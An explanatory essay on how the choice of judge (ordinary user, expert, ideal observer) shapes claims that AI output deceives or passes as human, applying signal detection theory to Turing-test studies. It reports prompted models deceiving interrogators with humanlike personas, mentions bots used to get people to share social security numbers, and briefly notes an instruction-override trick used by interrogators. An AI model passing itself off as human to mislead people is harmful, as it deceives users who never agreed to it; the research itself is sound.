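# Choosing the reference observer when judging whether AI outputs deceive or pass as human

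## What it means to pass as human or to deceive, and for whom

People who write about artificial intelligence often say that a model "passes as human" without specifying who is judging. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, passes when a reader takes its output for a person's, which depends partly on the text and partly on the reader. Claims that AI output deceives people also leave out the reader. A false statement about tax law might fool most taxpayers but hardly any tax lawyers.

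The reference observer is the person, group, machine or theoretical judge against whom one measures a claim that AI output deceives or passes as human. There are three main candidates. The ordinary user is a member of the public with no special training in spotting AI output. The expert examiner has training or experience that should help in spotting it. The ideal observer is a theoretical judge who knows how the evidence arises and makes the best possible use of it.

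A small experiment shows how much the choice of observer can matter. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build several systems that imitated the volunteer's replies. They mixed the imitations with real replies and asked judges to rank them by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, tended to rank one system's imitations above the real replies. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years picked the real replies most often. The panels were too small to be certain of the size of the gap, but the main difference between them was how well the judges knew the volunteer.

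Segersven and Henttonen (2026) write in *Cultural Competence in Context* that Turing test outcomes "are not properties of models alone". They draw on two decades of sociological research in which outsiders try to pass as members of a community. Judges in these studies catch the outsider when the judges' grasp of what marks a real member exceeds the outsider's fluency.

### Turing's game and its two standards

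The best-known test of passing as human comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to discuss, so he replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer and the woman tries to help, though both can claim to be the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

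Turing's test compares the machine with a human impostor. The machine has to fool the interrogator about as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, treats the man-woman game as part of the scoring and complains that readers often misunderstand it. One biographer dismissed the game as a red herring.

The baseline partly corrects for a gullible interrogator, who will also make many mistakes about the man, which raises the standard the machine must meet. The correction is only partial because an interrogator may know a lot about men and women but very little about computers. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, recently brought back the human impostor. Their judges chatted with a machine and a friend who were both impersonating one of the researchers. The judges picked the machine in 7 of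 10 rounds, but ten rounds are too few to rule out luck.

Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator" would make the right identification at most 70 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning. As Wellyanto and colleagues point out, these figures belong only to his prediction about the machines of around 2000, though many people have since treated them as the pass mark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the percentage and the time limit are adjustable settings of the test, which Turing fixed only for his prediction.

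The mix-up led to claims in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it fooled 33 percent of the judges in a competition. That exceeds the forecast's figure, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that another program had fooled half its judges in 1991. Both trials were too small to support a conclusion about the average interrogator.

Scholars still disagree about how to score the game. The entry on the test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three approaches. Some scholars use the forecast's threshold, which a machine meets if interrogators are right no more than 70 percent of the time. Some require the machine to convince interrogators that it is the human more often than chance, and some compare it with the man in the man-woman game. Suppose a machine fools interrogators in 35 percent of games, while men pretending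 to be women fool them in 40 percent. The machine meets the forecast's threshold, because interrogators are right only 65 percent of the time, but it does worse than chance and worse than the men. It would have beaten the men if they had fooled interrogators in only 25 percent of games.

None of these rules settles who the interrogator should be. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) objects that the conditions of the game "say nothing about the judge", although success depends heavily on how clever and knowledgeable the judge is. Diane Proudfoot, in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), thinks Turing did have a judge in mind. On her reading, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game, where "average" means not expert about machines. She cites a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that whether we find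 a thing's behavior intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself, and a 1952 radio discussion in which he discussed the jury.

But the phrase "average interrogator" comes from the forecast, so it is weak evidence about the test, and Proudfoot's case seems to rest mostly on the other remarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry doesn't specify how skilled the interrogator must be, and it gives more weight to a machine's success against skilled players. Even if Proudfoot is right about Turing, a bank that wants to know whether a chatbot could get past its fraud investigators would learn little from testing it against an average interrogator.

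### Source, truth and persuasion

Turing's interrogator judges who or what produced a text. Readers of AI output also have to judge whether it is true and how far it should change their minds. People use "deceive" loosely for mistakes about all three. A chatbot that claims to be a person can give its reader a false belief about who or what wrote the text. A made-up news story can give its reader a false belief about the world, whoever wrote it. An article with no false sentences may still change a reader's mind more than its evidence warrants.

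Researchers can measure the first two judgments separately. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants read news fragments and rate each on two sliders, one for source, from certainly machine to certainly human, and one for authenticity, from certainly fake to certainly legitimate. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that participants judged the truth of legitimate AI-written news correctly 65.8 percent of the time, but its source only 44.6 percent, which is worse than guessing. For fake AI-written news, the figures were 75.1 percent for truth and 58.6 percent for source. Source scores on AI-written items alone are hard to interpret, because readers who call nearly everything human will score badly on them regardless of their ability to tell the two apart. Still, these readers were clearly better at judging whether the news was true than whether a human or a machine wrote it.

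A message can also be just as persuasive when people know an AI wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The AI label did not weaken the effect, although 92 percent of the people who saw a label believed it. The label should not necessarily have weakened the effect, since a good argument for paying athletes is equally good if an AI wrote it.

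A regulator who learns that people can recognize AI text still knows fairly little about whether the text misleads them or influences them too much.

### Three candidate observers

Anyone who wants to know whether AI output is fooling people has to test ordinary users. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews research that includes six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, which is about chance. Such results describe a particular population at a particular time. Segersven and Henttonen list four things that decide the outcome of a Turing test: the model's competence in the domain, its prompt, the signs of membership that the human participants share, and how well those participants understand what AI can do. The last of these can change while the model stays the same, so a model that passes this year might fail next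 year because the public has learned more about AI.

An expert examiner is the right observer when the question is whether a skilled check would catch the output. Hayes and Ford give an example from the man-woman game. Sociolinguistic studies found that American women tend to use a wider range of color words than men, so a good judge would notice whether a player wrote "crimson" or just "red". An ordinary judge would probably miss it. Who counts as an expert on AI text is less obvious. In the research that *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reviews, training raised people's accuracy only to about 55 percent, while people who use language models every day for their own writing identified AI-written nonfiction with high accuracy. Experience with the tools may prepare an examiner better than a course in detection.

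Choosing an expert as the reference observer also leaves a problem unsolved. Hayes and Ford complain that the imitation game has no stable endpoint, because research can always turn up another cue like the color words, and a judge who knows it might catch a machine that fooled everybody before. The ideal observer provides that endpoint, so it suits somebody who wants to know whether there is any difference to find.

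Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes an ideal detector using two imaginary lotteries. One draws essays the way human writers produce them, and the other draws them the way an AI does. The detector knows each essay's chance of being drawn in either lottery. If there is no reason beforehand to favor one source, it attributes an essay to the lottery more likely to produce it. It will still make mistakes if some essays could have come from either lottery. A better detector couldn't avoid those mistakes, because the essay doesn't contain the information needed to prevent them.

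In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons people may fail to spot a machine. Human and AI texts may overlap so closely that nothing in them gives away the source, which they call a failure of encoding. Or the texts may carry that information but people don't use it, which they call a failure of readout. A standard Turing test cannot tell these apart, but the ideal observer can, since it does no better than chance only when the information is missing.

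Researchers don't have access to an ideal observer. Human writing doesn't even have one fixed probability distribution, as Schnell says, because a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different prose. Researchers therefore have to use the best detectors they can build. If one of these reliably tells the AI texts in a test from the human ones, the two sets must differ, but if they all fail, a better detector might still find a difference.

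All three observers can also judge truth. If an AI writes a misleading prospectus for an investment fund, one could ask whether it fools ordinary savers, whether an auditor would notice that it is misleading, or whether the document and the public record contain enough information to expose it.

### Thresholds

A threshold is a number that triggers something when a measurement reaches it, such as a label on a post, a restriction on a product or a scientific claim. Schnell imagines an instructor who pastes a student's essay into an AI detector and sees "98% AI-generated". If the school investigates every score above 95, this score would start a disciplinary case. But the instructor may not know what it measures. It could be the probability that an AI wrote the essay, the share of the text that looks AI-written, or just a score rescaled to look like a probability.

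The same output can fall on different sides of a threshold depending on who judges it. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of conversations from an earlier Turing test. In each pair, one conversation was between two people and the other was between a person and a machine, and the judge had to say which was which. The original human interrogators were right 54.58 percent of the time. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.92 percent of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was right 89.41 percent of the time. If the machines passed whenever the judge was right no more than 70 percent of the time, they would pass with the human interrogators and fail with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPTZero.

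The comparison is not entirely fair. The human judges had five minutes and had to think up the questions, while the software was given finished transcripts. The best software judges were also newer than the machines they were judging and may have been trained on similar output.

Which of these judges is more accurate depends on the system being judged, so no single one is the strongest. On the conversations involving Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, GPTZero was right only 59.02 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time. On those involving language models instructed to act like a nerdy, introverted college student, Claude's accuracy dropped to 59.04 percent, while GPTZero did well. Under the 70 percent rule, Eliza passes with GPTZero as the judge and fails with Claude, while the language models pass with Claude and fail with GPTZero. A claim that "an expert would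 catch it" therefore needs to specify which expert.

The number of judges matters too. In a Turing test in Finnish, Segersven and Henttonen preregistered that the model would pass if the judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed. But this threshold is easy to meet with a small panel. If every judge had reached a decision, 24 of the 36 would have had to be right for the result to be significantly better than chance. With 23 right, the model would still have passed, though it would probably have failed with a few hundred judges of the same ability.

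## Separating the ability to tell from the habit of answering

A pass rate, the share of trials in which judges take an AI for a human, depends both on how well the judges can tell the two apart and on how much evidence they want before they say "AI". Suppose two editors each read 100 essays by people and 100 by an AI. The first editor labels 69 of the AI essays and 31 of the human essays as AI. The second labels 31 of the AI essays and 7 of the human essays as AI. The two editors could be equally good at telling the essays apart, with the second more reluctant to say "AI", even though the AI's pass rate is 31 percent with the first and 69 percent with the second.

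Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separately measures how well people can tell two kinds of item apart and how readily they give one answer over the other. It applies wherever people have to make such judgments on uncertain evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from medicine. Radiologists in the 1940s found that they sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray. They disagreed partly because some would report a disease on weaker evidence than others.

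### Two distributions and a cut-off

The theory assumes that a judge sums up everything about an item in one number, which Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes as the strength of the evidence. Here the number is how much the item seems like AI output. An essay full of stock phrases might score high, and one with a rambling story about the writer's aunt might score low. Scores vary among both AI and human essays, so a graph of them shows two overlapping bell curves, with the AI curve further to the right. If the judge can't tell the essays apart at all, the curves lie on top of each other.

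The judge then picks a cut-off and answers "AI" whenever the score is above it. An AI essay above the cut-off is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A human essay above the cut-off is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of AI essays that the judge calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human essays that the judge calls AI. Subtracting these rates from 1 gives the miss rate and the correct-rejection rate, respectively. An AI's pass rate is the judge's miss rate, so it doesn't measure how the judge treats human essays.

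Lowering the cut-off gives a judge more hits but also more false alarms, and raising it reduces both. To get more hits without more false alarms, the judge needs evidence that separates the curves better.

### Calculating d′ and c

Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, with the standard deviation, the usual measure of a curve's spread, as the unit. The criterion, c, is the distance from the point midway between the peaks to the cut-off. Both come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

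d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its mean, so z(0.5) is 0. About 69 percent of it lies below the point half a standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.69) is about 0.5. By symmetry, z(0.31) is about −0.5.

For the first editor, d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 and c is 0. For the second, the rates of 0.31 and 0.07 give z-values of about −0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is again 1, but c is also 1. A positive c means a lean towards "human" and a negative c a lean towards "AI". Overall accuracy would hide the fact that the two editors are equally able to tell the essays apart, because the first judges 69 percent of them correctly and the second only 62 percent.

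A judge with a d′ of 0 is guessing. If there are equal numbers of human and AI items and the judge favors neither answer, a judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69 percent of the time, and one with a d′ of 2 is right 84 percent of the time.

The distinction matters for training because a course can raise people's hit rate just by teaching them to say "AI" more often, without making them better at the task. The course in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) carried this risk, since analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. But d′ rose by 0.36, while c moved only 0.12 towards "AI", a change that could be due to chance. Without training, people may lean the other way. Participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) tended to judge social media posts as human.

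### Live judges and transcript readers

Researchers usually report Turing tests as pass rates or accuracies, but the published percentages are often enough to calculate d′ and c. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reports a test in which 111 undergraduates played 616 games of up to five minutes. In each game, a student questioned one witness, either another student or a machine, and then said which it was. Most of the machines were OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions on how to behave, and the rest were the old chatbot Eliza. Another 50 people from the same population each read 50 transcripts and made the same judgment.

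The live judges correctly identified 60 percent of the machines and 71 percent of the humans. This gives a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.29, for a d′ of about 0.81 and a c of about 0.15. The readers correctly identified 53 percent of the machines and 73 percent of the humans, for a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.27. So the readers were a little worse at telling machines from humans and a little more inclined to answer "human".

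Most of the drop in hits, from 60 percent for the live judges to 53 percent for the readers, comes from lower sensitivity. If the readers had matched the live judges' d′ but kept their own false-alarm rate, they would have caught about 58 percent of the machines. The drop may be chance, however, since Rathi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

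The averages hide large differences between the machines. The team gave GPT-4o several sets of instructions. The TikTok instructions told it to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes, Sardonic told it to be moody and sarcastic, and Minimal told it only to persuade the interrogator that it was human. The table shows how the readers did with each set. The false-alarm rate is 27 percent throughout because there was only one group of human witnesses.

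| Witness | Judged human by readers | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliza | 12% | 88% | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o, Minimal | 30% | 70% | 1.14 |
| GPT-4o, Sardonic | 64% | 36% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, TikTok | 84% | 16% | −0.38 |
| Humans | 73% | | |

"GPT-4o passes" and "GPT-4o fails" are both true of the same model and the same readers, depending on a few lines of instructions.

Rathi and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the transcripts. It was right 49 percent of the time, against 60 percent for the human readers, and the researchers concluded that it is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. But GPT-4o called 81 percent of the witnesses human, which hurt its accuracy because nearly two-thirds of them were machines. It correctly identified 25 percent of the machines and mistook only 8 percent of the humans for machines. That gives a d′ of about 0.73 and a c of about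 1.04, so on these figures GPT-4o was about as able as the readers to tell humans from machines, but much more inclined to answer "human".

This doesn't quite refute their conclusion, because GPT-4o caught Eliza 84 percent of the time and may have done much worse on the other machines. If Eliza played a fifth of the machine games, GPT-4o caught only about 10 percent of the other machines (d′ of about 0.14), while the readers caught about 44 percent (d′ of about 0.47). GPT-4o may well be the worse judge of language models, but its low overall accuracy is poor evidence for that.

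### When d′ is negative

Readers judged the TikTok persona to be human more often than they judged real people to be human. Its d′ of −0.38 means that the machine's curve lies to the left of the human curve, so the machine seemed more human on average than the people did.

A lean towards "human" can't produce this result, because a lean moves the cut-off for all texts alike, as Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*. It can't make human texts look more like AI output than AI texts do. Stanislaw and Todorov mention two less interesting causes of a negative d′: chance, and judges who give one answer when they mean the other. Neither fits well here. The gap between the persona and the humans was statistically significant, though Rathi and colleagues tested it only after seeing the data. The readers were right about Eliza 88 percent of the time, so they understood which answer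 was which.

More likely, the readers relied on misleading cues. They often gave an informal tone as their reason for a "human" verdict, and the persona's instructions asked for that tone. A judge with a reliably negative d′ is responding to a real difference between the sources but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing all the readers' verdicts on this persona and the humans would have beaten chance, so the transcripts did contain information about who was human.

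*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), an earlier study by the same team, reports a more extreme case. With GPT-4 as the judge, real humans passed as human only 34.8 percent of the time, while the best GPT-4 witness passed 70.9 percent of the time. That gives a d′ of about −0.94 and a c of only about 0.08, so the judge barely favored either answer but was still wrong about most of the witnesses.

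### Why a 50 percent pass rate is not indistinguishability

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had 402 interrogators each talk for up to five minutes with one randomly assigned witness. The interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 percent, Eliza 22 percent and the human witnesses 67 percent.

Jones and Bergen use 50 percent as the pass mark because at that rate interrogators are no better than chance at identifying the machine. They find this easier to justify than the 30 percent that people derive from Turing's forecast. They recognize that careless interrogators, or too few of them, could also produce a result near 50 percent, so they decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass only if they also found in the same experiment that Eliza's pass rate was below 50 percent. Eliza's rate was below 50 percent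 and GPT-4's was not significantly different from it, so they concluded that GPT-4 had passed.

Fifty percent is the right benchmark only if the interrogators also call half of the humans human, but they called 67 percent of them human. If nothing in GPT-4's conversations had given it away, it should also have passed 67 percent of the time. It passed 54 percent of the time, 13 points short. The interrogators' hit rate for GPT-4 was 0.46 and their false-alarm rate was 0.33, so d′ is about 0.34. For GPT-3.5, which passed exactly half of the time, d′ is about 0.44. The Eliza check doesn't fix the benchmark, because it only shows that the interrogators could spot a much cruder machine.

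The gap could be far larger. If judges recognized 95 percent of humans and still took a machine for a human half the time, d′ would be about 1.6. The 50 percent mark can also be too strict. If suspicious judges called only 35 percent of humans human, a machine indistinguishable from a person would also be judged human 35 percent of the time, and so fail the test.

A d′ of 0.34 is a rough estimate. Jones and Bergen report that the humans' pass rate was significantly higher than GPT-4's, with a p-value of 0.017. A simple comparison of the two percentages, each based on about 100 games, gives weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.05 and a 95 percent confidence interval for d′ from about 0 to about 0.7. GPT-4 may have been nearly indistinguishable from a person in this setting, but showing that would require a d′ near zero with a narrow confidence interval, which takes many more games.

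In an earlier paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) considered a stricter rule, under which a machine passes if judges call it human as often as they call humans human. This is equivalent to requiring a d′ of 0. They worried that the rule might be unfair to the machine, which has to deceive the interrogator while the human only has to be honest. That worry is reasonable if the test is meant to measure the machine's intelligence, but the difference in difficulty doesn't matter if the question is whether people can tell the two apart.

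A tendency to favour one answer can also distort comparisons between groups. In the 2024 test, older interrogators were less accurate, and Jones and Bergen suggest that younger people might be harder to fool because they have had more exposure to new technology. But the older interrogators may have been just as able to tell humans from machines and more inclined to answer "human", which would lower their accuracy because three-quarters of the interrogators faced a machine. Each person judged only one witness, so the data can't separate the two explanations for any individual, though one could calculate d′ for each age group.

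### The ROC curve and forced choice

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate describe a judge at one cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots both rates at every cut-off, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. A guessing judge's curve is the diagonal, since the two rates are equal at every cut-off. A better judge's curve bows towards the top left corner, where there are many hits and few false alarms. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and an area below 0.5 corresponds to a negative d′.

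Researchers can draw this curve by asking judges for confidence ratings, without persuading them to change their cut-offs. Landy explains that with a five-point scale from "surely human" to "surely AI", researchers can first count only the top rating as "AI", then the top two, and so on, which gives four points on the curve.

Confidence ratings can show that a model is able to tell AI messages from human ones even when its plain answers don't. Laubrock asked four commercial language models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. No model labeled more than 16 percent of the AI messages as AI under any wording of the question, so all four seemed unable to recognize them. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings gave an ROC area between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the wording. It generally rated AI messages as more AI-like than human ones, but its cut-off was so high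 that it rarely answered "AI". For the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, the area was between 0.20 and 0.34, so it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI ones.

The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen AI item scores higher than a randomly chosen human item. That makes it equal to the accuracy one would expect in a forced choice, a test in which the judge sees one item of each kind and has to say which is which. The judge in a forced choice needs no cut-off and can just pick the item that seems more like AI. The formula for sensitivity is

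d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

The √2 arises because the judge compares two varying scores, whose difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. Having a human item to compare with makes the task easier, so a judge with a d′ of 1 is right about 76 percent of the time in a forced choice, compared with 69 percent for single items and a neutral cut-off.

Forced choice largely removes the lean towards "human", because the judge has to call one item human and the other AI, however trusting or suspicious they are. The judge may still favor a position, such as the first item or the one on the left, and Landy notes that people in perception experiments often do. Researchers can address this by putting the AI item in each position equally often and calculating c for the two positions. Zhao and colleagues checked their human interrogators for such a preference and found no systematic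 one.

Under these conditions, a pass rate of 50 percent does mean that the judges can't tell the two apart. Turing's game, with two hidden players and one interrogator, was a forced choice, and so is the modern three-party Turing test. *Inverse Turing Bench* also used a forced choice, between paired conversations, so its results can be converted directly to d′, which was about 0.16 for the human interrogators, about 1.09 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 1.77 for GPTZero.

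Turing's 70 percent figure also corresponds to different levels of detectability in different kinds of test. In a forced-choice test, 70 percent accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74. In a test with one witness at a time, equal numbers of humans and machines, and no bias toward either answer, it corresponds to about 1.05. A machine can therefore be easier to detect and still meet the same threshold if the interrogator talks to only one witness.

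A drawback of forced choice is that it measures only whether people can tell AI and human messages apart. Outside the test, people rarely have a human message to compare with a suspicious one, so they must decide how much evidence is enough. Predicting how often they will be deceived also requires knowing that cut-off.

### Where the cut-off should be

The best cut-off depends on how common AI output is and how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the base rate, the share of items that are really from an AI. The likelihood ratio of an essay is the probability that an AI would produce it divided by the probability that a person would. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an AI wrote the essay are [p / (1 − p)] times the likelihood ratio. Saying "AI" has the lower expected cost if these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the rule, which is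 to say "AI" when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

An ideal observer would follow this rule because no other rule has a lower expected loss on the same evidence. If the scores form two bell curves with the same spread, the best c is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by d′.

Suppose an AI wrote 5 percent of the essays, both mistakes are equally bad and d′ is 1. The best judge would flag an essay only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which corresponds to a cut-off of c ≈ 2.94. Only 0.7 percent of AI essays and 0.03 percent of human essays score that high. Out of 10,000 essays, this judge would flag about 4 of the 500 AI essays and about 3 of the 9,500 human ones. The first editor, who has the same ability but a neutral cut-off, would catch about 346 AI essays but wrongly flag about 2,900 human ones.

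The AI in this example passes more than 99 percent of the time, even though the judge has some ability to detect it and is right as often as anyone with that ability could be. It passes because AI essays are rare and the evidence is seldom strong enough to outweigh that. If missing an AI essay were 19 times as bad as accusing an innocent writer, the best cut-off would be neutral, and the same judge would catch 69 percent of the AI essays.

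A pass rate from an experiment in which half of the items are AI output doesn't directly apply to a setting where 5 percent are. Sensitivity should carry over better, as long as people in both settings have the same evidence and pay the same attention. Jones and Bergen expect AI systems to deceive people more often outside the laboratory, where nobody has told people to look out for a machine. That could happen because people set a higher cut-off, pay less attention and so have a lower d′, or both.

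Landy reports that when one kind of item becomes rarer or one kind of mistake has worse consequences, people typically move their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough. Players in the 2023 online test may have made such an adjustment. Machines were the witnesses in 83 percent of the games that Jones and Bergen analyzed, and players generally leaned towards answering "AI". The researchers thought this might be because players assumed that few humans were online. They had already removed 2,104 games by players who had met a machine in each of their last three games, because feedback suggested that these players had come to expect one.

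Laubrock tested language models for the same skill by telling them what share of the texts in the study came from an AI. Raising that share from 20 to 80 percent changes the odds that a text came from an AI, before anyone reads it, from 1:4 to 4:1. An ideal observer's odds for every text should therefore rise by a factor of 16. Base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, raised their odds by less than this, while most models trained as assistants raised theirs by more.

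### Where d′ can mislead

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves have the same spread. If they don't, d′ changes with the cut-off even though the judge's ability stays the same. Suppose that human items have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI items have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. For a judge with a cut-off at 0.5, the formula gives a d′ of 0.75. If the same judge moves the cut-off to 2, it gives 1.5.

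Unequal spreads are common. Cacioli (2026, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*) measured how well three language models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal spreads in every condition, as researchers often do in studies of human memory. Unequal spreads are also likely in Turing tests that put Eliza and a well-instructed GPT-4o in the same category, because the scores for "AI" will then range from those of an obvious machine to those of a very convincing one. GPT-4o's d′ of 0.73 as a judge came from a much stricter cut-off than the readers', so unequal spreads are another reason not to read too much into it.

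Researchers need confidence ratings to detect the problem, because a single hit rate and false-alarm rate aren't enough. With ratings, they can also use the area under the ROC curve, or a measure called d<sub>a</sub>, which divides the distance between the peaks by a kind of average of the two spreads.

Rates of exactly 0 or 1 cause a different problem because they make z infinite. A judge who never labels a human text as AI would have an infinite d′ after correctly identifying a single AI text. Stanislaw and Todorov describe two common corrections. One replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items of that kind. The other adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, even when no rate is 0 or 1.

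With few trials, the correction can determine the result. If a judge makes no false alarms on 10 human texts, the first correction sets the false-alarm rate at 0.05. For a judge who makes none on 100, it sets the rate at 0.005, which makes that judge's d′ 0.93 higher for the same hit rate. In the 2023 online test, Jones and Bergen used the second correction to calculate a d′ for each interrogator, as a check on their findings about which kinds of people were most accurate. But 47 percent of the participants had played only one game. With this correction, a person who plays one game gets a d′ of 0.67 if the verdict is right and −0.67 if it is wrong, whether the witness was a human or an AI. For those players, d′ showed only whether the verdict was right and could not separate ability from a lean toward one verdict.

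Pooling the answers of many judges avoids extreme rates, but it usually makes the judges look less able than they are. Suppose we pool the second editor, who has a d′ of 1 and a c of 1, with a third who has the same d′ but is very quick to accuse, with a c of −1. The third editor catches 93 percent of the AI essays and accuses 69 percent of the human writers. Together the two have a hit rate of 62 percent and a false-alarm rate of 38 percent, which gives a d′ of only 0.62, well below the 1 that each editor has alone. The pooled c is 0, even though both editors are strongly biased in opposite directions. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise pooling only people with similar sensitivity and response biases.

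All the d′ values above for groups of human judges come from pooled rates, so they probably somewhat understate how well the typical individual could tell humans from machines. We can't determine by how much for the 2024 test, because each interrogator gave only one verdict. Each transcript reader gave 50 verdicts, which is enough to calculate a rough d′ and c for that reader.

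## The case for the ordinary user

Researchers can calculate d′ and c for any judge, but first they have to decide whose answers to collect. The natural choice is the people who will see the output, because it can harm them. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an article about his research, the cognitive scientist Ben Bergen says that many people would like to use bots to get others to share their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. Most of the targets would be ordinary users, and an expert's ability to recognize the bot wouldn't protect them unless the expert saw the messages first.

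Suppose a bot writes to 10,000 people. The expected number who take it for a human is 10,000 times their average miss rate. The miss rate of an examiner or an ideal observer doesn't affect that number.

A miss rate is a good measure of how many people a machine deceives, but a poor measure of how humanlike the machine is, because it also depends on people's habit of answering "human". Someone who could have spotted the bot but never thought to check loses as much money as someone who couldn't have spotted it. The difference matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since a warning might be enough for the first person but not the second.

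Sometimes a developer can simply ask users whether they thought they were talking to a human. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* reports on 92 people who talked to a health chatbot called HeartBot. Afterwards, 31 of them (34 percent) wrongly said they had talked to a human. We can't calculate d′ from this without a false-alarm rate, but it does show how many users were mistaken.

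### Ordinary judges in Turing's game

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran Turing's game with ordinary people as the interrogators. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, half as the interrogator and half as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person.

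The machines were GPT-4.5, LLaMA-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and Eliza. The researchers instructed some versions of the first two to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. They instructed the versions without a persona only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background such as recent news. The table shows how often interrogators chose each machine as the human in the 1,023 games analyzed.

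| Machine | Online workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 76% | 69% |
| LLaMA, persona | 65% | 45% |
| LLaMA, no persona | 47% | 26% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 42% | 28% |
| Eliza | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 25% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human 73 percent of the time, and Eliza 23 percent. In a forced choice, 73 percent corresponds to a d′ of about −0.86, so GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the humans did. For Eliza, d′ is about 1.03, so the interrogators were paying enough attention to spot a crude machine.

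Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online workers and fifteen-minute conversations. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired by then, with GPT-5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time, LLaMA with a persona 56 percent and Eliza 17 percent.

These interrogators had advantages that people rarely have in daily life. They knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, they had a real person to compare it with, and they had nothing else to do. Yet they made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, but few people did either. Such poor questioning is part of the reason machines pass as people, and it would not show up in a test with skilled interrogators.

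### How well the public does elsewhere

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Seventeen studies, with a total of 2,285 participants, found no convincing sign that people could beat chance. Six found that they could, and the rest reached no clear conclusion. People did best with voices and worst with text.

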